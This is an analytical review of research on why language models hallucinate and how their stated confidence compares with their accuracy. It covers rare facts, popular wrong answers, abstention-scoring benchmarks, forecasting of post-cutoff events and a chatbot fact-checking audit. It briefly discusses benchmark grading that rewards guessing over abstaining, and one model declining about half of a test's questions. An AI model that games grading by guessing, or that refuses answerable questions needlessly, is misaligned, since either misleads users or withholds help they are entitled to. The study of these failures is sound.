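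Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 records from it. As the singleton rate increased from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

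This supports the predicted link between singletons and errors, but the slope is half what the rule of thumb suggests, with a singleton rate of 20% corresponding to an error rate of roughly 10%. The result is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the bound. It shows that the rule of thumb works only when δ is small. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise uses the bound on the condition that the model is sufficiently calibrated.

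In their second experiment, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data, which made the model overconfident about those facts but left the singleton rate unchanged. In some bigram models, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false records. The repetition had shifted probability towards facts the model had learned and away from the uncertain region that produced the false records. So a model can become less calibrated while making fewer false statements, and a developer who measures only one of the two will miss the tradeoff.

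The results from neural networks are more mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements, but repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chat models, so the 8% to 10% reduction is probably the better guide. All four models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a large model trained from scratch with known singleton rates. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so the test was not fully independent of them.

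The central claim of the grading argument is simple arithmetic and needs no experiment, but no one has shown how much benchmark grading has contributed to the behaviour of actual models. Kalai and colleagues state that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, which is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment showed that a method for reducing errors can look worthwhile under one grading rule and not under another. To show that grading causes overconfidence, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different rules and compare them.

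Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that confidence targets also have a practical weakness. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could learn to follow a stated target but keep guessing when there is none. They also note that grading without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use and can test whether a model can assess how serious a mistake would be without being told. A wrong guess about what an acronym means does little harm, but a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could injure someone.

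## Benchmark evidence on rarely mentioned facts

The singleton bound predicts that a base model will get some facts wrong because they are missing from its training text, but it does not predict how confident the model will be in those answers. Benchmarks can measure that confidence if researchers can tell which facts are rare.

### Estimating rarity without the training data

Chen and colleagues estimated popularity from links between Wikipedia pages. Other studies use page views, the number of times people open a subject's Wikipedia page. Some use sitelinks, which connect an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to the pages about it in different languages. A subject with pages in 100 languages is probably well known. Others use co-occurrence counts, which are more specific because they give the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

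Page views measure how often people look something up, which can differ from how often they write about it. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, therefore compared page views with the probability that each of 22 open models gives to a name without a question around it. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85, and was lowest in the smallest models. Page views are thus a reasonable but imperfect guide to how often a model has seen a name.

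A popular subject can still have rare facts. Articles about a famous film usually name its director, but few name its assistant editor. Co-occurrence counts partly account for this, although an article can mention two people without saying how they are connected. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that among facts with similar counts, models were more accurate when the count was high relative to the subject's popularity, meaning that the fact was one of the main things written about the subject.

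These proxies all depend on Wikipedia, so they miss what people write elsewhere. Abdallah and colleagues list text in other languages, specialist collections and synthetic training data as gaps. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds no agreed definition of the long tail. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and sorts rare knowledge by language, culture, specialist field (rare diseases, for example) and date. A festival known to millions of Amharic speakers could have few page views, while a fact from last month could have many but be missing from the training text.

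*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) showed that models learn common facts much more readily than rare ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and found that accuracy rose with the subject's Wikipedia page views. Other researchers have since used PopQA to study confident errors after post-training. Lower accuracy on rare facts does not by itself make a model overconfident, because its confidence could fall by the same amount.

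### Confidence on films, songs and basketball players

Ni and colleagues measured the accuracy and confidence of GPT-3.5 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, taking the average token probability of an answer as the model's confidence. They used three sets of questions that other researchers had built from Wikidata: 10,964 about who directed a film, 2,157 about who performed a song and 13,309 about where a basketball player was born. The films had the most sitelinks, followed by the songs and then the players.

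Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell from 0.53 on films to 0.31 on songs and 0.13 on players. Confidence fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.84 and 0.76, so the overconfidence gap widened from 0.34 on films to 0.63 on players. The questions in the three sets also cover different kinds of facts, so the subjects' obscurity may not be the only cause.

When the models got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, they clearly tended to name well-known places. In the five open models, 69% to 79% of the wrong birthplaces were more popular than the true one. GPT-3.5 kept naming the same large cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, and the typical one had 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the true birthplace. The tendency was weak or absent for films and songs, where 44% to 64% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right one. A wrong name picked at random from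 the same kind of people would be more popular about half the time.

Ni and colleagues then asked whether models are more confident in wrong answers that are popular. They calculated rank correlations among the wrong answers, holding the other popularity measures constant:

| Link with confidence in wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
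| Popularity of the answer, open models | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the answer, GPT-3.5 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

In the open models, confidence in a wrong answer rises with the answer's popularity on films, less on songs, and hardly at all on players. The figures for players cover only three models because the others got too few questions right. Confidence also rises with co-occurrence on films and songs. A model that names a film's producer as its director is likely to be more confident than one that names an unrelated person. Co-occurrence is the better predictor on songs in all six models, but popularity is the better predictor on films in four of them. Ni and colleagues suggest that the link with popularity disappears on players because nearly all the wrong answers are big cities, which vary little in popularity. They also note that these correlations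 do not show that popularity causes overconfidence.

### How much popularity helps a correction

Right answers tend to appear alongside the subject more often than wrong ones. For questions about films, the typical right answer appeared with the film in 9 to 24 Wikipedia articles, depending on the model, and the typical wrong answer in 0 to 2. Ni and colleagues used this difference to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network on half of the questions, using each answer's token probability and three popularity measures to predict whether it was right. On the other half, mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

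Without popularity, the network still achieved most of that improvement, lowering the ECE to 0.052 using only the token probability. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts confidence values to fit observed accuracy while keeping their order, reached an ECE of 0.038 and reduced mean confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. Mean confidence in wrong answers is easy to improve by accident, however, because lowering every confidence value reduces it.

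Popularity improved discrimination between right and wrong answers. Adding the co-occurrence count raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, whereas isotonic regression left it almost unchanged. With all three popularity measures, the network correctly classified 83.7% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 77.1% using token probability alone. When Ni and colleagues used the models' own estimates of popularity instead of looking it up, the share rose only to 79.0%.

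The correction works less well on subjects it wasn't fitted on. When the researchers fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the ECE was 0.147 with co-occurrence counts and 0.137 without them, compared with 0.041 and 0.031 in the equivalent test within a single set. Co-occurrence counts still improved the ranking on the new subject, but the AUROC gain fell from about 0.04 to under 0.02.

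### A multiple-choice test with popular wrong options

Abdallah and colleagues studied popular wrong answers by changing the options while keeping the question fixed. They took 12,210 questions from four existing sets, had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each, and chose three for each version of the question. In the baseline version, the three wrong options are random. In the "popular trap" version, all three are more popular than the right answer, as measured by page views, and in a reverse version they are all less popular. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter it picks.

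In their most striking result, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 0.45 for unpopular choices to 0.03 for highly popular ones. The design of the questions largely produces this fall. The detailed figures come from the popular trap, in which the most popular option is always wrong. The researchers scale popularity so that this option scores 1, and call any option above 0.7 highly popular. The right answer can pass 0.7 only if all three wrong options score even higher, so a model that picks a highly popular option will almost always be wrong, whatever it has learned. In the detailed figures, accuracy rose from 0.46 for options of low popularity to 0.57 for medium, then fell to 0.04 for high.

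Abdallah and colleagues report that models chose a more popular option in 99.8% of their errors on questions they could answer without options. The trap also guarantees this result, because all of its wrong options are more popular.

The versions use the same questions, so comparing them is more informative. Making the wrong options more famous did not make these models wrong more often. Over the 22 models and four question sets, mean accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. The trap did not increase overconfidence either, at least on the largest set, which has 9,584 questions. Mean confidence on that set was 57% and accuracy 45% with random options, compared with 59% and 51% in the trap, so the overconfidence gap narrowed from 12 to 8 percentage points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule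 out because they have little to do with the question.

Larger models were also less accurate when the right answer was less popular. On 874 questions that need several steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 67% of the time when the right answer was the most popular option and 59% when it was the least popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65% to 55%. This is good evidence that popularity can lead a capable model to a wrong answer. The researchers measured confidence only in the open models, so it is unclear whether the larger models were also more confident in those wrong answers.

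Another version makes "None of the above" the right answer and offers one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. The models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time. They chose the popular option 34% of the time, which leaves an average of about 28% for each obscure one. The models' tendency to pick a name rather than reject all three was much stronger than their modest preference for the popular one.

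The study's correction lowers the probability of popular options, so it does best in the popular trap, where those options are always wrong. It raised mean accuracy by 32 percentage points there, 7 with random wrong options and 2.5 in the reverse version. The 7-point gain is the best guide to ordinary tests, whose wrong options are not chosen by popularity.

### Recommendations from large catalogues

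Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested stated confidence in recommendations. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, received a list of 30 films, toys or local businesses from one person's history and suggested ten more, with a confidence from 0 to 100. A suggestion counted as correct if it existed in the catalogue, whether or not the person would like it.

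Nearly all the suggested films existed (97% to 99%, depending on the model), but only 39% to 51% of the toys did, with businesses in between. Each model's mean confidence changed little between catalogues, staying within 67 to 86 across all twelve combinations of model and catalogue. As a result, all four models were underconfident on films and overconfident on toys. Overall, they were underconfident in seven of the twelve combinations.

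Ravikumar held back one item from each person's history and divided people by how popular that item was. On toys, Mistral Large's hit rate was 52% for people whose held-back item was in the more popular half and 28% for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 50% and 40%. Mean confidence was almost the same for both groups. This is an indirect measure of rarity because it uses the popularity of the held-back toy, not of the toys the model suggested. The difference was smaller for local businesses, and too few people had rare films to test.

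Because confidence hardly varied with accuracy, it was nearly useless for filtering. Ravikumar removed low-confidence suggestions at four levels of strictness for each combination of model and catalogue, giving 48 results. The largest reduction in the share of nonexistent items was 1.65 percentage points, and the median reduction was 0.02. In 18 of the 48 cases, the remaining suggestions were worse than the full list.

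These results may depend more on how the models were asked for confidence than on the rarity of the facts. Ravikumar suspects that the models rated how good each suggestion was, not how likely it was to exist. Mentioning the catalogue in the prompt had large and inconsistent effects on the business suggestions. Llama 3.3 70B's mean confidence rose from 75 to 86, and its share of nonexistent businesses fell from 12.9% to 1.5%. Claude's confidence fell from 67 to 53, even though its suggestions also improved. The models never saw the catalogues, so a real toy missing from Amazon's data would count as an error.

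Grading was also difficult. A commonly used program for matching similar titles placed 94% of a sample of toys in the catalogue, while a human annotator placed 49% there. The audit therefore used a language model as the judge. The model's overall rate for toys was close to the annotator's, but it misjudged about one toy in five.

### Obscure subjects and popular answers

Ravikumar found overconfidence on rare items, whereas Abdallah and colleagues associate it with popular options. These findings are compatible because a question can have a rare subject while the answer given is popular. If a model has not learned where an obscure basketball player was born, it may name a large city. Such errors would show up as overconfidence about rare subjects when grouped by player and as overconfidence in popular answers when grouped by city.

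The evidence that models are overconfident about rare subjects is stronger than the evidence that a popular wrong answer attracts extra confidence. Ni and colleagues and Ravikumar used different tasks and different measures of confidence, and both found that accuracy fell much more than confidence on rare subjects. The evidence about popular wrong answers consists mainly of the correlations on films and songs. Popular answers are also often right, so popularity alone is a poor warning sign. For example, a large city is a suspicious answer only when little connects it with the player.

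Neither study separates rarity from difficulty. Some of Ni and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty explains much of the wider gap. GPT-3.5 got 35% of the basketball questions right with a mean confidence of 0.79, and Llama 3 8B got 36% of the song questions right with the same mean confidence. The gap was about the same size wherever accuracy was similar, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models are different.

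### Tests that count abstentions

A model can avoid errors on rare facts by declining to answer, and two prominent benchmarks record whether it does. One is SimpleQA, which sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues found four leading models overconfident on it.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a harder test from the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The test does not measure how rare each fact is, but the questions are meant to be ones that only an expert could answer. It reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and two other scores:

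Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together for two different reasons. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Both figures would rise if it learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on. They would also rise if it learned nothing and guessed on all 30, getting 6 right.

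| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 10 |
| After learning 20 facts | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| After guessing instead of abstaining | 46 | 54 | 0 | 100% | −8 |

Learning the facts raises the hallucination rate from 50% to 75% without adding any wrong answers, because the model abstains on fewer questions. Guessing adds 24 wrong answers. The index rises when the model learns the facts and falls when it guesses, so it distinguishes the two cases, which accuracy and the hallucination rate do not.

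Both patterns appear in real models. In the table, the 2025 scores come from Jackson and colleagues, and the 2026 scores come from Artificial Analysis's later results. The remaining figures are approximate and were calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | −10 | 49% | 81% |
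| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort (2026) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gave only slightly more wrong answers. The main difference is that it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.5, by contrast, has accuracy close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's but gave many more wrong answers because it abstained less. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44, among models released by early September 2026. Artificial Analysis now labels the test version 1.1, so small differences between older and newer scores may not mean much.

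Models can improve at abstaining without learning more facts. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 for that model in late 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 33, but Artificial Analysis lists their accuracy as nearly the same, at 56% and 55% respectively, so the gain must come from fewer wrong answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, rates two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, as equally knowledgeable, with 38.8% of replies matching the facts. However, 30% of Llama's replies were false, compared with 59% of Gemma's, and Llama abstained on most of the other questions. Frequent abstention also makes a model less useful, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions in the same test.

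A high hallucination rate does not by itself show overconfidence. Of Claude Fable 5.1's answers that were graded right or wrong, about 26% were wrong, but a calibrated model would have the same error rate if it answered whenever it was more than 50% sure and its confidence in those answers averaged 74%. A negative index is better evidence, because it means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones even though the prompt told it to answer only when confident. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above zero.

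Even a negative index may exaggerate the problem. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. If a calibrated model is 90% sure of each of ten answers, it should get about nine right, but a filter that favours difficult questions is more likely to keep the one it gets wrong. Models can therefore look more overconfident on this test than they would on expert questions not filtered for difficulty.

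## Benchmark evidence on unfamiliar and very hard questions

A question can be unfamiliar to a language model because of its subject, format, language or date, or because it has no answer. A question about a newly described beetle has a new subject. Judging someone else's answer is a new format for a model trained mostly to answer questions. Last week's election falls after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The question "In which year did Napoleon visit Japan?" has no answer because he never went.

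It is hard to establish that a question is new to a model because developers train models on much of the public web. A test set that has been online for a year may be in the training text. Michael and colleagues warn that this is likely for SciQ, one of their own sets of science questions. Writing a new question only partly avoids the problem, because the facts needed to answer it may be old. Questions about events after the training cutoff give the best guarantee of novelty, since the training text cannot include reports of those events.

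Unfamiliar questions also tend to be harder than familiar ones. As with rare facts, a wider gap may therefore reflect difficulty alone.

### How the gap changes with difficulty

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study by publishing their planned analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. They report overall confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which average 81% and 72% when weighted by the number of questions, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points either way.

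That gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. The table averages the results over the eleven models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT English, reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT, law-school logic | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval, predicted age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
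| HaluEval, judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

On the two easiest sets, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. Testing only on SAT English questions would have suggested that language models are underconfident in general. Difficulty does not explain all the variation, since models were more underconfident on SAT English than on SciQ even though the SAT questions were slightly harder for them.

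The average for the logic questions combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, with an average accuracy of 37% and an average confidence of 78%. Both groups answered the same 86 questions, so subject or wording alone can't explain why one group was overconfident by 41 points and the other was slightly underconfident. How hard a question is depends on the model, and the overconfident models were those that got most of the questions wrong.

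Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy because the person or model only partly detects the added difficulty.

Noise can produce the pattern even in a model with perfect calibration. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model can tell which kind it is facing, but only 75% of the time. Among the questions that seem easy, three quarters are easy, so the chance of a right answer is

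0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

By the same reasoning, the chance is 0.6 for questions that seem hard. The model reports 80% and 60% accordingly, and it is right 80% and 60% of the time. If a researcher now sorts the questions by their real difficulty, the results look quite different:

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 |
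| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The hard-easy pattern is therefore weak evidence of a defect. It shows that the model's confidence does not fully reflect how hard each question is for it, and the same is true of any calibrated forecaster with imperfect information.

The example also shows why models are nearly always found to be overconfident on very hard benchmarks. If a researcher tested this model only on the hard questions, it would report 65% confidence and get 50% right. Its confidence matches its accuracy on the full mixture of questions but is too high once the easy ones are removed. An unfamiliar subject could have the same effect if the model is less accurate on it and does not lower its confidence to match. A correction fitted on the mixture would not help, because the model is already well calibrated there.

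Michael and colleagues attribute part of the overall gap to this effect, since their tests include enough hard questions to produce it. A model may also fail to detect that it lacks relevant knowledge. They suggest this matters most on questions outside its training data.

### A test in which the model can see the difficulty

In most tests, a model has to guess how hard a question is. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that the question itself contains this information. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at which they will die, and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Predicting within a narrower range is clearly harder, and the task is otherwise the same.

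The test also replaces right-or-wrong marking with an exact probability. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, the chance that a guess of k is within r years is

p(k, r) = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and S_i is the chance that a person now aged a lives to age i. Both come from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. The original plan was to score each guess only as inside or outside the range. The change removes the effect of luck in individual cases, so the researchers can compare each stated confidence with the probability it should have matched.

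At the hardest level, where the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being correct was 9.6%. At the easiest level, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two levels, while the true probability rose by 82 points.

Ten of the eleven models made guesses with an average chance of being right between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the 56.8% for the best possible guesses. Yet their average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3. These ten models differed mainly in how well they judged their chances, so poor predictions do not explain the mismatch.

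Michael and colleagues measured this sensitivity by regressing overconfidence on difficulty, defined as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is correct. A slope of 1 means that confidence stays the same however hard the question is, and a slope of 0 means that overconfidence doesn't depend on difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with the size of the window. Slopes averaged 0.73 for the six models they class as chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.48 for the chat models and 0.94 for the reasoning models. The two groups differ in many ways besides how long they reason, so these figures do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

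LifeEval was a new test, but it was based on public life tables that some models might have memorised. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in all 8,261 responses, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22% of them. The share was about 71% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for o3, and zero for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. Some of the best-calibrated models may therefore have been recalling a familiar table.

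Memorisation probably does not fully explain these results. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed strong evidence of it in only one of 751 responses, and its slope was 0.18. The slope hardly changed when the researchers kept only the 692 responses with no sign of the tables. The evidence for other reasoning models is weaker, because only 35 to 45 responses each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 passed the same filter. The check also relies on what a model writes down, so it can miss memorised figures that the model uses without mentioning them.

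LifeEval gives the clearest evidence in the study that some models fail to lower their confidence enough when a question is obviously difficult. It gives much weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions, because life expectancy is a familiar subject and the questions differ only in three numbers or labels.

### Changes of format and language

In HaluEval, the model reads a short passage, a question and an answer, and only has to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. About 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 54% for o3.

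HaluEval differs from the other sets in more than its format. Its prompt told the models that the supplied answer was their own earlier answer and that they must not change it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models are more confident in an answer that appears to be theirs. HaluEval was also the only set on which the models did not have to reason before giving a number. Any of these differences could have raised confidence, and the large difference between two successive Claude models suggests that a model's reaction to such a prompt is hard to predict.

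Asking about the same subject in several languages gives a more natural comparison. A University College London study for UNESCO, reported in IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, found that average accuracy on climate questions was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A model with these accuracies that was equally confident in every language would be about 10 points more overconfident in Swahili than in English. The figures cover only accuracy, so they show where overconfidence could arise but not whether it does.

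### Forecasts of events after the training cutoff

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a benchmark of 1,531 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on whether events will happen. The questions cover sport, politics, entertainment, companies and other subjects. Nel tested five models on 300 of them, all of which closed in October or November 2025. The outcome was "yes" in 40% of cases.

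The dates make it very unlikely that the models had seen the outcomes. However, Nel gives October 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and includes questions that closed from early October, so a few outcomes could have been in their training text. Even when an outcome is new to a model, the type of question is familiar, because the training text covers, for example, thousands of earlier football matches.

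The models had to answer yes or no and give the probability of "yes" from 0 to 100. Their published expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Nel also compared each model's Brier score with the 0.24 that a constant forecast of 40% would get. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227, while the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. The 40% forecast has an unfair advantage because it is based on the actual share of "yes" outcomes, but a constant forecast of 50% would also have beaten those four models, with a score of 0.25.

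These scores have a serious problem. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave a "yes" probability below 50% only once, although a "no" answer should come with a low probability of "yes". It most likely reported confidence in its own answer instead, so that "no, 95" meant a 95% chance of "no" but was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". The prompt encourages this reading because the request for the probability of "yes" is followed immediately by a statement that if the model is 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time.

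The last two columns of the table show how far each model's answers and probabilities disagree.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Published ECE | "No" answers | "Yes" probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
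| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |

The two columns nearly agree only for Claude Opus 4.5, so its much lower ECE may come partly from the model following the instruction about what to report.

The mean confidence figures avoid the problem, because they count a "yes" probability of 5% as 95% confidence in "no". On this measure, all five models were overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 points. If GPT-5.2 was rating its own answers and was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE would equal its overall gap, about 0.15. Its Brier score would be about 0.25 instead of 0.433, based on a rough reconstruction from the published error rates. GPT-5.2 would then score almost the same as the constant forecast, which would remove the basis for Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration much worse.

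When the models were more than 90% confident in an answer, they were still wrong 15% of the time in the best case, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 32% in the worst, Qwen3-235B. This happened even though the prompt had told them to be calibrated.

Three hundred questions are also too few for fine comparisons. Chance could shift a model's measured accuracy by about 5 points in either direction, which could explain the 4.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 but not the larger gaps for the other four models. A small sample also inflates the ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same spread of probabilities as Claude Opus 4.5 would still have an ECE of about 0.06, because the outcomes in a bin of 30 questions seldom match the forecast exactly.

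The samples for individual subjects are even smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 36% of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, which Nel suggests may reflect greater inherent uncertainty or less training data. But its Brier score on them was 0.240, about what it would have got by answering 50% each time, so it was often wrong without being very confident. On 19 questions in a category called "Mentions", its accuracy was higher, at 53%, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.357, which requires some confident errors. Low accuracy and overconfidence did not go together in these two categories, though both samples are too small to support a general claim.

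KalshiBench cannot show whether novelty widened the gap, because Nel did not test the same models on comparable questions from before their cutoffs. Such a test is possible, since the full collection goes back to 2021. The comparison with people is also weak, because the Brier scores Nel cites for the best human forecasters, 0.15 to 0.20, come from other questions. Forecasters can also read the news, while the models received only the question and the rules for settling it.

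The gaps between confidence and accuracy are no wider than the difficulty of the questions would suggest. The models in KalshiBench were right 64% to 69% of the time, compared with the 60% they would have scored by answering "no" to every question. Michael and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points on BoolQ, where accuracy was 82% and the questions were probably familiar. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and prompts, but it gives no sign that models are unusually overconfident about events after their training cutoff.

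### Questions that have no answer

Napoleon never visited Japan, so any date a model gives for his visit is wrong, whereas a forecast may turn out to be right. If a model answers 100 such questions with dates, its accuracy is zero, so its overconfidence gap equals its mean confidence. A calibrated reply would reject the premise or give any date a probability close to zero.

If the marker counts "he never went" as a right answer to a question with a false premise, a model can be both confident and calibrated. But a model that rejected every premise would get full marks on a test with only false premises. A useful test therefore also includes similar questions that do have answers, such as what year Napoleon invaded Russia, with wrong answers and needless refusals reported separately.

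The benchmarks described above measure how confident a model is once it has to answer. KalshiBench requires a yes or no, and Michael and colleagues excluded the few replies that amounted to "I'm not sure". These designs cannot show whether a model would have chosen to answer, which matters more when the right response is to refuse. The grading argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives some reason to expect models to answer when they should refuse, at least if they were trained only on answerable questions.

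### Recent events in deployed chatbots

Tests of commercial chatbots show what answers users get when facts change. They are harder to interpret than tests of a model on its own, because a chatbot may search the web and its developer may update it without notice. A wrong answer about a recent event can come from old training text, a failed search or an outdated page.

For its audit *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT,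 Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and dates the start to mid-July. If each chatbot answered every question once a day, the total would come to about 7,700 answers.

Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic topics. A recurring weakness was presenting old information as current. TRT Haber reports that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate replaced by £9.95 in June 2025. When asked what year England last won a major football tournament, some chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others.

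One error came from a calculation rather than stale information. When asked on 4 August how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini's answer was 12,210. It had found a total of 14,526 for the year up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was right, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. A user would have seen a precise figure with no sign that Gemini had calculated it.

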